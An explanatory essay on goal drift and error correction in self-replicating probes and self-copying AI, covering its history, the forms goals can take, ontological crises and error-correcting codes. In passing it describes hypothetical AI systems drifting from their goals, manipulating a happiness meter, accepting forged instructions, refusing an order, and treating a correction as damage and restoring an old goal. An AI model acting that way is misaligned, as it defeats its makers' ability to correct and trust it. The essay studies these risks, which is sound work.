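# Goal drift and error correction in self-replicating AI copies and probes

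## Self-copying machines and the ways their goals could change

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to other stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the late 1940s that a machine can in theory build a copy of itself, though he never applied the idea to space travel. Such probes are appealing because they would make exploring the galaxy cheaper. A civilisation that wanted to visit every star in the galaxy with ordinary spacecraft would have to pay for about a hundred billion of them. With self-replicating probes, it would pay for only a handful, which would start building the rest from asteroids and comets around other stars.

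Nobody from the home planet would ever inspect most self-copying probes, so a goal given to the original probe would have to survive every copying step intact. An AI program that copied itself from computer to computer would raise the same problem on a much shorter timescale.

Robert Freitas published an early design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes its payload as a 450-tonne robotic factory that would land and then grow to full capacity. The factory had excavators and haulers, chemical and material processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, power systems and computers. It also had maintenance "wardens" and verification testers to look after the rest of the factory.

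### Copying a program and building a machine

A program that copies itself reads a string of symbols and writes the same string somewhere else. A simple comparison shows whether the two strings are identical. Engineers are extremely good at this kind of copying. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives the example of ordinary computer memory, where every bit leaks away and the computer has to rewrite it thousands of times a second, with a negligible number of undetected errors.

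Building a machine is less exact than copying its blueprint, because ore varies, tools wear, and two parts that both pass inspection still differ slightly. A sensor built from a perfect blueprint can still misread. The machine must also be able to make all its own components, including the tools that make them, which the computer scientist Michael Arbib called the fixed point problem.

*More Recent Developments*, a chapter in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of the field, distinguishes three kinds of replicator. Standard-replicators make exact copies, evo-replicators make copies that can pass on inherited changes and so evolve, and maker-replicators can build other things besides themselves. A probe has to be a maker-replicator because it must produce rockets and mining equipment. Its designers want to stop it from also becoming an evo-replicator.

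Evolving programs have existed since the early 1990s. Physical self-copying machines are much less advanced. The laboratory versions need specialised surroundings, and none has shown significant evolution in practice. Claims about what would happen to a self-copying factory on an asteroid after a thousand generations therefore rely on evidence from software and biology.

### One probe and its instructions

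A probe might have orders to settle its star system, send copies to the next ones, and fill its own system with happy lives once there is nowhere left to settle.

A faithful copy still pursues the goals the first maker gave the line of copies, here all three. An altered copy has different goals, for whatever reason. It might have lost the last order, or kept the words but come to mean something else by "happy". Goal drift is the movement of a system's goals away from those it was given. It can happen in one jump or through small steps that each look minor.

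The happy lives use resources that a copy could otherwise use to make more copies. Settling does not take resources away from copying, since it is how the probes multiply. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs when inherited traits make some copies multiply faster than others. If altered copies leave 102 descendants in each generation for every 100 left by faithful ones, their growth advantage, usually written *s*, is 0.02.

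Because the third instruction takes effect only after settlement ends, a copy that has lost it behaves exactly like a faithful copy until then. An observer who watched only its behaviour might see nothing wrong for millions of years. Such a copy need not be dangerous to anyone, but it never does what the makers sent the probes out to do.

### How the question arose

The idea of self-copying space probes came out of an argument about aliens. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that a civilisation might send physical probes instead of radio signals, and in 1975 Michael Hart argued that the absence of visitors on Earth is evidence that nobody is out there to send them. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) retells this history. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler combined both ideas with von Neumann's self-copying machines. His probe would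 carry a "self-reproducing universal constructor", which he defined as a machine "capable of making any device", given materials and a program (quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*).

In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan version of his 1980 paper, Tipler (1981) estimated that launching three probes would make at least one success nearly certain. The total cost would be about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The probes would cross the galaxy in 300 million years with the rockets of the time, or in about 4 million years at a twentieth of the speed of light. Both times are much shorter than the age of the galaxy. Tipler concluded that, since no probe is here, no other civilisation has had the means to send one.

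He also saw that reproduction might be imperfect, and that a bad copy might lack the program that keeps the machine under its makers' control. He offered three answers. The designers could integrate the control program so closely with the rest that a copy without it would fail to reproduce. The probes could found colonies of the makers' species, which would destroy any machine that strayed. Or the makers could accept the loss, because a free machine of human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal and an heir to their civilisation. The last answer denies that losing control is a problem, and it will not comfort anyone who thinks the purpose of the project was to create happy lives.

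Readers of *Physics Today* objected before the better-known critics did, in letters published in March 1982 under the heading "Extraterrestrial intelligence". The physicist Gregory Benford wrote that the machines would mutate as life does, since "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction", and that cosmic rays would steadily add more changes. The machines might then change their motivations, compete with their makers for raw material, or come home to destroy the biosphere. He expected a prudent society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj thought the machines would eat each other first, once the signal they used to recognise their own kind broke down. They also argued that infallible self-repair would take infinite energy. That is probably true, but a designer only needs an error rate low enough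 for the number of copies planned.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), calling his conclusion that humans are alone solipsistic. As Wiley reports their argument, they also held that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the machines to wipe out the home world or to break every limit on their growth, until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. An earlier article on Centauri Dreams adds that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler had. That assumption affects how fast a runaway line would become unstoppable, but not how likely one is to start.

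Wiley thinks that Tipler had answered them in advance. As Wiley retells it, the restrictions on faulty reproduction could go so deep that any mutated copy would be stillborn, and "a simple checksum might suffice". (A checksum is a number computed from a file, and a mismatch reveals that the file has changed.) Wiley seems to have added the checksum himself; Tipler compared his safeguard to the constraints that genetic engineers build into modified cells. A checksum depends on a routine that computes it and rejects the copy if it doesn't match, so damage to that routine disables the protection. Tipler's version has no separate routine that could be damaged, but nobody has shown how to write a program that needs the wish for happy lives as much as the ability to smelt iron in order to reproduce.

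Wiley also defends the probes by comparing them with the human body. Filling the galaxy takes about 10^11 replications, while a body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that, even without clever engineering, the risk of a cancerous line of probes should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. But he assumes that a probe goes wrong as rarely as a dividing cell does, which is the point in dispute.

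He also proposes a test for prejudice against machines. If a runaway scenario seems absurd for a band of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, it should seem absurd for the probes too. The test has some force against the idea that mindless machines would eat everything, but it works against him on goal drift, because a band of wise humans who travelled for four million years would almost certainly have different goals by the end.

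In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised another difficulty, which is that altered probes might prey on the unaltered ones and so stall the expansion. Wiley replies that the predators would start behind the front and could hardly catch probes that travel outwards at top speed and stop only to copy themselves. If he is right, the unaltered probes would survive at the front, though they may lose many of the systems behind it.

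In 2012, Carl Shulman asked on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, what would happen to the purpose of self-replicating probes. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. He argued that the Eudaimonians lose almost nothing, since they can expand at nearly full speed first and create the happy lives afterwards, and carrying the extra instruction takes very little of a probe's resources. He also argued that substantive mutation would be many orders of magnitude rarer in probes than in living things, because computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which store extra symbols so that damaged data can be restored.

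A commenter under the post objected that the argument assumes no mutation in the goal system that would let a line without happy lives do better at the front. Another comment, apparently from the economist Robin Hanson, called for "a lot of foresight and self-control", and someone replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human. That seems right at launch, but the patience may not last through 20,000 copies, and error-correcting codes only partly address that problem.

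### Four ways to lose a goal

They settle only part of it because a goal can be lost in at least four ways, and only one of them involves storage.

Data errors are changes to the stored instructions, such as those caused by Benford's cosmic rays. A particle can flip a bit, or the copying routine can drop a line, leaving the new probe without its third order. The stored file then differs from the original, so comparing it with an intact copy reveals the damage.

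A building error leaves a probe's instructions intact but makes the machine carry them out wrongly. The new probe has an exact copy of all three orders, but a flaw in its processor makes it skip the third, or its instruments show unsettled stars when none remain, so it never moves on to creating happy lives. A checksum on the instructions would detect neither fault. If the flaw is in the equipment the probe uses to build its offspring, they may inherit it.

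Learning can change a probe's goal without any fault. A probe that must mine unfamiliar asteroids and repair itself for centuries needs a good deal of intelligence. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, notes that the AI has to be capable enough to run the probe yet constrained so that it does no harm. A system that learns revises its picture of the world, including its idea of what "happy" means. After ten thousand years among machines, a probe might conclude that a smoothly running factory is as happy as anything can be, even though the original text of its goal would still be undamaged in its memory.

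The remaining way is deliberate change, by the copy or by an outsider. *More Recent Developments* recounts a 1991 argument by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin that artificial organisms might rewrite their own inherited instructions on purpose. A probe could do this for a reason that seems good to it, such as faster settlement. Designers may also give outsiders a way to change the goal by letting probes accept new instructions. Tipler wanted to radio new designs to his probes after they arrived, so that they would never be obsolete, and Shulman suggested that a probe might carry an order to obey later instructions. Either arrangement lets the makers correct a mistake, but it also lets anyone who can imitate them replace the goal. The forged file will pass a checksum test if the forger supplies a matching checksum with it.

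Selection does not belong on this list, because it multiplies or removes altered copies but does not create them. The clearest demonstration is Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, in which small programs competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves. Ray introduced occasional copying errors, which supplied the variation. Because memory and time were limited, faster copiers took over, and parasites that Ray had not designed appeared. These parasites had lost the ability to reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code to copy themselves.

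Tierra's programs had no purpose beyond copying, so nothing in them corresponds to the happy lives, and Ray wanted evolution, whereas a probe's designer would try to prevent it. But in both cases, selection can act only on differences introduced by copying errors or other changes. Selection can also help the designer, since an alteration that slows a probe's reproduction will tend to die out without intervention. The worrying case is an altered copy that drops a value that takes resources to pursue and uses those resources to make more probes.

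### Total copies and generation depth

How many chances a goal has to go wrong depends on whether one counts total copies or generation depth. The total number of copies is how many machines exist, while generation depth is the number of copying steps between the first machine and a given descendant. People easily confuse the two, though they can differ enormously.

Suppose the galaxy has 10^11 stars and each gets one probe. If every probe builds one copy per round, the population doubles each round and reaches 2^37, or about 1.4 × 10^11, after 37 rounds. That is enough for every star, and no probe is more than 37 copying steps from the original. Making a billion copies of a computer program takes only 30 doublings, or a single copying step if every copy is made directly from one master file.

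Probes have to travel, however, so the distance they cover determines how many generations they go through. On the faster of Tipler's schedules, a probe crosses 5 light-years in 100 years and spends another 100 building its successors, so the frontier advances 5 light-years every 200 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. A lineage that starts at one edge and stops every 5 light-years reaches the other edge after 20,000 generations and 4 million years.

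Suppose that one copying step in a billion (an invented rate) produces an altered copy, and that altered copies pass on the alteration and breed at the same rate as faithful ones. Making 10^11 probes then causes about 100 new alterations, however the copying is organised. A probe 37 copying steps from the original has a chance of about 4 in 100 million of having an alteration in its ancestry. For a probe 20,000 steps from the original, the chance is about 1 in 50,000, which is more than 500 times higher, even though the error rate and the number of machines are the same.

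Wiley's comparison with the human body sets total replications against total cell divisions and leaves out the length of the lineages. A biologist commenting on Centauri Dreams pointed out that most body cells can double only about 40 times, which is one way the body restrains growth. Forty doublings would give about 10^12 probes, enough for the galaxy. But if each generation traveled 5 light-years, a lineage with that limit would stop 200 light-years from home.

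The number of copying generations is partly the designer's choice. On the same figures, a probe that flies 50 light-years between stops spends 1,000 years travelling and 100 years copying itself, so its descendants cross the galaxy in 2,000 generations, or about 2.2 million years. That is a tenth of the generations and just over half the time needed with 5-light-year flights. Short side branches would reach the stars passed along the way. But each probe has to keep its instructions and machinery sound through a flight ten times as long.

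## Deciding what has to stay the same

An error-correcting code preserves a badly written order as exactly as a well-written one, so a probe's makers have to decide what form its goals will take before deciding how to protect them. They have at least five forms to choose from.

A written rule is a text, like the probe's three orders. A scoring function, which economists call a utility function, gives a number to every possible state of the world, and the probe chooses the actions it expects to lead to the highest number. Trained weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training has adjusted. A goal held in weights shows in the network's behavior, but nobody can point to the part that contains it. A stored mind is a complete thinking program, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that has learned the makers' values, and the probe wakes it to judge hard cases. The last option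 is an order to obey later messages from home. The sizes below are rough guesses.

| Form | Size | A case nobody foresaw | Home falls silent | One broken part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Kilobytes | The probe has to guess what the words cover | No effect | A lost "not" reverses an order |
| Scoring function | Small, but useless without the probe's model of the world | A definite score, possibly an absurd one | No effect | A flipped sign makes the worst outcome the best |
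| Trained weights | Terabytes | An answer that is hard to explain | No effect | Usually a slight change that is hard to notice |
| Stored mind | Perhaps petabytes | The mind thinks it through | No effect | A damaged judge gets many cases wrong |
| Order to obey home | Kilobytes | Home decides | The probe has only its last orders | One forged message misleads every probe that accepts it |

Writing can preserve a goal for a long time, but not in much detail. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023), which argues that advanced AI could keep a set of values unchanged for millions of years, uses the Bible as an example. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but they recorded too little of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. The third order has the same gap,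 because a probe can't tell from the word "happy" whether a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's counts as one life or a thousand.

Their remedy is to store the goal as one or more minds that can consider the details of a case and decide. An AI mind could first spend a long time asking the makers how they would interpret their values in edge cases. It could also carry a lot of data about the makers, to predict what they would have thought about a new case.

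A mind that makes its own judgments can disagree with its makers. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes two routes to aligned autonomous systems: a broad set of values with rules for ranking them, or artificial moral agents that share human moral standards. It considers the second route unrealistic for now and says nothing guarantees that such an agent would have the same values as people. Emulating the makers avoids having to teach their values to an AI, but Forethought points out that humans want things for themselves. Two copies of one person may quarrel because each wants its own happiness.

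Size matters less than ambiguity. Shulman guessed that a probe's programs, star charts and technical library might fill many exabytes, and that instructions about happy lives would add one part in a billion. For one exabyte, or 10^18 bytes, that is a gigabyte, enough for several hundred thousand pages of text. A neural network's weights add nothing if the probe already needs the network to operate. In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden considered protection that stores every bit as 25 bits. He thought this would be a serious burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. If a stored mind takes up a petabyte, a thousandth of an exabyte, protecting only the mind would add 2.4 per cent to one exabyte of data, while protecting everything aboard the probe would turn that exabyte into 25.

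### Asking home or carrying the answer

Shulman's alternative to an order to obey later instructions was to give the probes the full criteria for what they should eventually produce.

How soon later instructions reach the frontier depends on how fast it moves. On the faster of Tipler's schedules it averages a fortieth of the speed of light, so an order sent a million years after launch catches up about 26,000 years later. Shulman had much faster probes in mind. If the frontier averaged 99 per cent of the speed of light, an order sent only 1,000 years after launch would take 99,000 years to reach it. The delay matters little for the third order, which applies only when settlement ends, and the makers could use the time to think about what a happy life is. But a probe 50,000 light-years from home has to wait 100,000 years for an answer to a question.

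Where distance allows, Forethought leans towards having a central body interpret an institution's goals when those goals are very complex. Supervisors can check more easily whether a system means to do what the centre wants than whether it holds a long list of subtle values. A loyal system will ask about a case it doesn't understand, while one with a nearly correct copy of the values may act without asking. Central rulings also keep parts of the institution from acquiring slightly different values and coming into conflict over them. A single interpreter is a single point of failure, but the institution could reduce that risk by having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

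That helps against one bad interpreter, but not against a slow change in the whole home civilisation. After four million years, the people sending the orders may have little in common with the makers except the secret key that proves a message is genuine. A probe that obeys them has followed its instruction perfectly, but the happy lives may still never exist. A civilisation that only wants to outlive its sun can avoid much of this problem by settling a few systems within a few light-years, where questions and answers take only years. A civilisation that wants to settle the galaxy has to send its values with the probes.

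### Why identical copies can behave differently

Two probes with the same program can do opposite things without either having drifted. Suppose probes A and B are bit-for-bit identical, and a single star lies between them. Both start by assigning a 50% chance that a sister probe has already settled it. Settled stars have a radio beacon, which a survey misses one time in ten, and unsettled stars have none.

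Probe A hears the beacon, learns that it has nowhere left to settle, and starts creating happy lives. Probe B hears nothing because a flare on its own star drowns out the signal. B started with even odds that the other star was settled and expected to miss a real beacon one time in ten, so its estimate falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9 per cent, and it launches another probe. An observer who saw only their actions would think that one of them had lost one of its instructions. Replaying A's recording to an unused copy of B's program would test this. If the copy decides what A decided, the goals match and the probes differed only in what they had heard. Forethought suggests that separated colonies that meet again with different ways of pursuing one goal settle their differences by a procedure fixed before departure and preserved exactly.

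The replay gets harder to interpret once the probes have learned. A probe that stores what it learns in its weights matches its sister only at launch. For this reason, Qin, Luan and colleagues argue in *Governable Individuals* (2026) that robots that keep learning in the field need to be governed as individuals rather than as one model. Even a probe with fixed weights can behave differently in different surroundings. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) put matching questions about values to four AI models, first as multiple-choice items and then as tasks to carry out as agents, and their value priorities differed strikingly between the two settings. A probe's makers therefore can't test a network in conversation and assume that it will have the same priorities when it runs a factory. The result doesn't show that a model's goals change, since choosing an answer and carrying out a task are different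 activities.

Whether learning endangers a goal depends on how separate the goal is from the rest of the mind. If the goal is an explicit scoring function that learning never changes, preserving the values mostly means preserving the file that stores it. Humans, the only example of general intelligence available to Forethought, seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experience can shift.

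The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), treats that mixture as an advantage. He distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A goal is stored if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system. It is stable if some constraint keeps the system from drifting away from the goal when it deliberately changes itself. It is possessed if the system's ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would rebuild the goal, and its control over behaviour, after someone deleted the sentence. He compares possessing a goal to being an honest person, who notices deceptions, finds evasion tiring and remembers the consequences of past lies. Such a person would probably stay honest after losing any one of these traits.

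Suppose a cosmic ray erases the third order in three probes. The first probe only stores the order, so the order is lost. In the second, the order is also stable, but it is still lost because the constraint covers only changes that the probe chooses to make. The third probe possesses the goal, so it writes the order again from its memories of why its makers sent it and what they said about happy lives.

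To keep goals stable, Goertzel (2024) used contraction in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. Contraction is a mathematical condition under which each round of change multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9, a system that starts one unit from its resting point is at most 0.35 units away after ten rounds and 0.00003 after a hundred. He sketched the proofs but did not complete them. He also doubted that making part of an AI unchangeable would work, because changes in the other parts often bypass it.

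Goertzel's newer condition also covers accidental damage. The system's ordinary operation has to pull it back towards its goal, and damage may push it away only in proportion to the size of the damage. Engineers could measure this by copying a system into an isolated test environment, deleting the statement of its goal, erasing supporting memories, and timing the recovery. If two repair routes rebuild different goals from the same damage, Goertzel concludes that the system never held one definite goal. He believes his own OmegaClaw agents can have goals, but in the essay he reports no measured recovery and describes the experiments as still to come.

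For a probe, possession looks more useful as a backup than as the main method. The regrown version is only roughly equivalent to what was lost, and small differences could add up over 20,000 generations. An intact copy of the original text restores the order exactly.

### When the concepts stop fitting

Learning can change what a probe means by "happy", and it can also replace the whole model of the world that gave an order its meaning. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls the second change an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the model it uses to describe its surroundings, and its goal refers to things in that model. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model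 may contain no atoms as clearly defined objects, so the goal would no longer refer to anything.

He proposed translating the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. A translation φ turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over states of O₀. The new state's score is then the probability-weighted average of the scores that the old scoring function, U, gives those O₀ states. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model match as closely as possible the other's predictions about the results of actions and the readings of sensors.

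He tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, the new right end translated into the old right end, and the new middle square translated into the old second or third square, with a probability of about one half each. The goal survived because only the new right end scores 1.

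The same translation would have worked less well for a different goal. If the robot had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the translated goal would give the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, a partial success that its makers never considered. The method also relies entirely on predictions, so it cannot distinguish two states in the old model that lead to the same observations and the same later states. "A happy mind" and "a machine that acts exactly like a happy mind" might be such a pair, and the third order depends on the difference between them.

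De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, which may not hold for a probe that redesigns itself. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings don't depend on the agent's theory. He rejected that because a reading only stands in for what the makers want, and the agent could manipulate it, as a probe ordered to keep a happiness meter high might do by adjusting the meter.

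A stored human mind would respond to a change in the concepts its goals depend on as people do. People still wanted warm rooms after they learned quantum physics. Nobody can write down the method they used to keep that goal, and de Blanc recommended studying it. Forethought considers shifting concepts an especially difficult source of drift.

### Telling drift from learning

A probe that never changed its views would be useless in an unfamiliar star system, so its makers need to know which changes should worry them. Forethought lists three warning signs. A system may endorse options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. It may have disagreements it can't resolve with systems that had somewhat different experiences. Tools that read its internal processing may also find doubt about its original principles. The paper offers these as signs that a system is behaving badly or that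 nobody can tell whether it is, so they are reasons to investigate but don't prove bad behavior.

In one hypothetical case, a probe's first order is to settle its star system, which means dismantling the moons for material. The probe discovers that animals under one moon's ice seem to feel pain, and it refuses to dismantle that moon. Its makers never imagined this situation and might well have refused too.

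All three signs appear. A fresh copy from the archive, which knows nothing of the animals, rejects the refusal, as does a sister probe that has seen only dead moons. A scan of the first probe necessarily finds doubt about an order, since the probe is disobeying one. If the archive copy and the sister probe change their minds after seeing the survey data, the disagreement was about facts and the first two signs disappear. The third remains, and its meaning depends on the source of the doubt. If the probe refuses because it still cares about happy lives, it is using one of its makers' goals to limit another, and a ranking of the three orders would have settled what it should do. If it has stopped caring about any of them, it has drifted.

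Briefing a fresh copy can also hide drift. Suppose a probe thinks for a thousand years and concludes that creating new happy lives has no value, and that only lives which already exist matter. A fresh copy hears the argument and agrees. The first sign has gone, but so has the third order. Perhaps the makers would also have found the argument convincing, or perhaps it exploits a weakness that every copy shares. Forethought's other safeguards, such as resetting systems to an earlier state or taking a majority vote, don't show which is true. Forethought concedes that these methods suppress every kind of change, including changes through reflection that many people would want.

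One reader of Goertzel's essay raised the same problem about possession. Goertzel's measure can detect that a system has moved away from its goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified revision, so a system that deeply possesses a goal might treat a correction as damage and restore the old version. A probe that possessed its third order this firmly might restore it even after home had sent a better one.

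Testing a probe's present state can't settle these cases, because a good argument and a bad one can lead to the same new belief. The makers can instead specify in advance which ways of changing they accept. Forethought thinks it could be good to build institutions that resist all but a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For the probe, the protected core would be a procedure as well as a text. For example, a revision of the third order might count only if it came from home with a valid key, or from a stored mind that had heard the case for and against. The makers would have to accept results they can't foresee. If they endorse reflection and it ends in rejecting happy lives, a probe that stops creating such lives is still faithful by their own rule.

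## Copying and storing the data without errors

Once the makers have decided what form a probe's goals will take, every machine in the line has to carry the resulting file unchanged. Damage to stored data is the best understood of the four ways to lose a goal. Engineers can predict how many errors to expect and, if the damage behaves as they assumed, make that number as small as they like.

### The error budget

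An error budget is the number of mistakes that the makers will tolerate across the whole project. To see whether a design keeps within it, they multiply three quantities:

expected wrong bits = bits in each copy × number of copies × chance that a bit is still wrong after repair

Suppose each probe carries 10^18 bits (125 petabytes) and the fleet grows to 10^11 probes, one for every star in the galaxy. The fleet then holds 10^29 bits. To keep the chance of even one wrong bit across the fleet at or below 5%, the chance of error for each bit has to stay below 5 × 10^-31.

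Suppose also that 1 per cent of stored bits flip between one repair and the next. This is a harsh assumption, because ordinary computer memory on Earth has roughly 1.5 × 10^-11 flips per bit per day and would take almost two million years to reach 1 per cent. But a probe faces more radiation, and its memory chips may come from a factory on an asteroid. At 1 per cent, an unprotected probe would have 10^16 wrong bits.

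### Majority voting

The simplest protection is to store each bit several times. To repair the data, the computer reads every copy of a bit and replaces any that differ from the most common value. With three copies, the most common value is wrong only if at least two have flipped. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of having flipped, the probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.000298. This is about 34 times lower than for a single copy, but a machine that stores 10^18 bits would still have about 3 × 10^14 wrong.

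| Stored copies of each bit | Chance that a bit stays wrong | Wrong bits per machine | Wrong bits in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10^16 | 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 9.9 × 10^-6 | 9.9 × 10^12 | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| 21 | 3.2 × 10^-17 | 32 | 3.2 × 10^12 |
| 39 | 5.7 × 10^-30 | 5.7 × 10^-12 | 0.57 |
| 41 | 2.2 × 10^-31 | 2.2 × 10^-13 | 0.02 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the errors by a factor of about 25, so 41 copies meet the budget but 39 do not. A probe at the end of a lineage 20,000 generations deep, with one repair per generation, would have about four chances in a billion of carrying any wrong bit.

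A fleet 25 times larger would need only two more copies of each bit. For the same reason, protecting less data saves few copies. If the goal takes up a billionth of the data, or 10^9 bits, meeting the same budget for the goal alone still takes 29 copies of each bit. The makers also need to protect the rest of the data, because a flipped bit in the program that reads the goal could change what the probe does even if the text of the goal is unchanged.

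Voting with 41 copies turns 125 petabytes into more than 5 exabytes, which is a lot of memory to build at every star.

### Why 9 per cent extra is enough

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that reducing errors does not require more and more storage. He wrote about messages sent down a noisy line, but the same mathematics applies to a stored file, which is a message to a later reader.

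Shannon gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 bits a second and gets one bit in a hundred wrong. The line delivers less than 990 bits of information a second, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. He uses an extreme case to show why subtracting the errors isn't enough. If the noise were so bad that the output had nothing to do with the input, about half the bits would still match by chance. Subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the line delivered no information.

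The right amount to subtract is the information needed to locate the errors. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick ten positions out of a thousand, and singling out one of them takes 78 bits. The number of errors also varies from one second to the next, which adds a few more. Shannon's formula gives the exact figure per bit:

−(0.01 × log₂ 0.01 + 0.99 × log₂ 0.99) = 0.081

The line therefore loses 81 bits of information in every thousand sent, so it can carry at most 919. Shannon called this maximum the line's capacity. He proved that a suitable code can send data at any rate below the capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no code can do so at a higher rate.

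At this level of noise, a probe therefore needs at least 1,088 physical bits (1,000 / 0.919) to store 1,000 useful bits. With this overhead of about 9 per cent, 125 petabytes of data need at least 136 petabytes of storage, instead of more than 5,000.

Long blocks make this possible because their damage is more predictable. A block of 1,000 bits has ten flips on average, but about one block in five has more than 12. A block of a million bits has 10,000 flips on average, and the chance of more than 12,000 is below 10^-80. An ideal code that can correct 12,000 flips per million bits therefore almost never fails, and it needs only about 10 per cent extra storage. Making the blocks longer reduces errors further without increasing the share of extra bits.

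Shannon proved that such codes exist but did not say how to build them. Forethought notes that the best modern codes come close to his limit.

### How a code finds the damage

Most practical codes rely on parity checks, which are rules that a chosen group of bits must contain an even number of 1s. In 1950 Richard Hamming published a code that protects four data bits with three check bits and is small enough to work by hand.

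Of the seven positions, 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data bits, and 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The computer sets each check bit so that its group has an even number of 1s. The data 1011 becomes 0110011.

If a cosmic ray flips the sixth bit, the stored bits become 0110001. Check 1 still passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, the position of the damaged bit, so the computer flips it back without comparing the data to the original.

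The code fails when two bits in a block flip. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, so the computer flips position 5, which was correct. The block now has three wrong bits and passes every check. At 1 per cent noise, about one block in 500 has two or more flipped bits, and the code still needs 75 per cent extra storage. Its blocks are far too short to approach Shannon's limit.

Hard disks and 5G phones use much longer low-density parity-check codes, in which thousands of bits share a large set of checks and each bit belongs to only a few of them. The decoder looks for bits that sit in many failing checks, flips the ones most likely to be wrong and runs the checks again, until every check passes or it stops without success. If it stops without success, the remaining failed checks show that the block is bad, and the computer can fetch it from somewhere else.

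### Repairs on a long flight

All these figures describe the damage between one repair and the next, so the length of that interval matters a great deal. Von Neumann (1952) worked out what happens without repairs in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures on building dependable machines from undependable parts. If a memory cell flips with probability ε in each period, the chance that it still holds the right value after *s* periods is

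½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

As *s* grows, this falls towards one half, at which point the cell's contents are no more reliable than a coin toss. Gács (1986), also writing about reliable computing with faulty parts, concluded that information stored anywhere during a computation decays and needs active maintenance.

A probe that flies 50 light-years between stops spends 1,000 years in transit. Suppose it stores 41 copies of each bit, and 1 per cent of the stored bits flip each century. If it votes every century, the ten votes per flight leave about 0.2 wrong bits in the whole fleet. If, with the same radiation and storage, it shuts down to save power and votes only on arrival, the formula gives 9.1 per cent of bits flipped, and the vote leaves about 7 million wrong bits in every machine.

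The efficient code does even worse, because at 9.1 per cent noise Shannon's limit rises to 79 per cent extra storage, and a code built with 9 or 10 per cent extra would fail on practically every block. Long hops reduce the number of copying generations, but a probe benefits only if it keeps repairing its memory on the way.

Ordinary memory needs much less frequent votes or far fewer copies. At the rough rate for Earth, five copies of each bit and a daily vote would have about a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping one petabyte free of errors for a billion years. Voting once a century would let through about 130,000 wrong bits over the same period. More frequent repair often helps more than extra copies. With 41 copies, for example, halving the interval between votes cuts the errors by a factor of roughly a million. The gains stop when the repair routine makes more mistakes than it fixes.

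Repairing stored data on a schedule doesn't help if the whole storage device wears out, for instance when a magnetic disk loses its magnetism. The probe has to move its data to new hardware before the old hardware fails, so it must carry spares or make them in flight.

### Computing without errors

A probe also has to compute, and a computer that makes mistakes can ruin data that its memory has kept perfectly. Von Neumann began with the same idea of voting. Three identical machines do the same job, and a voting component passes on the majority answer. If each machine errs with probability η and the voter errs with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is

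ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

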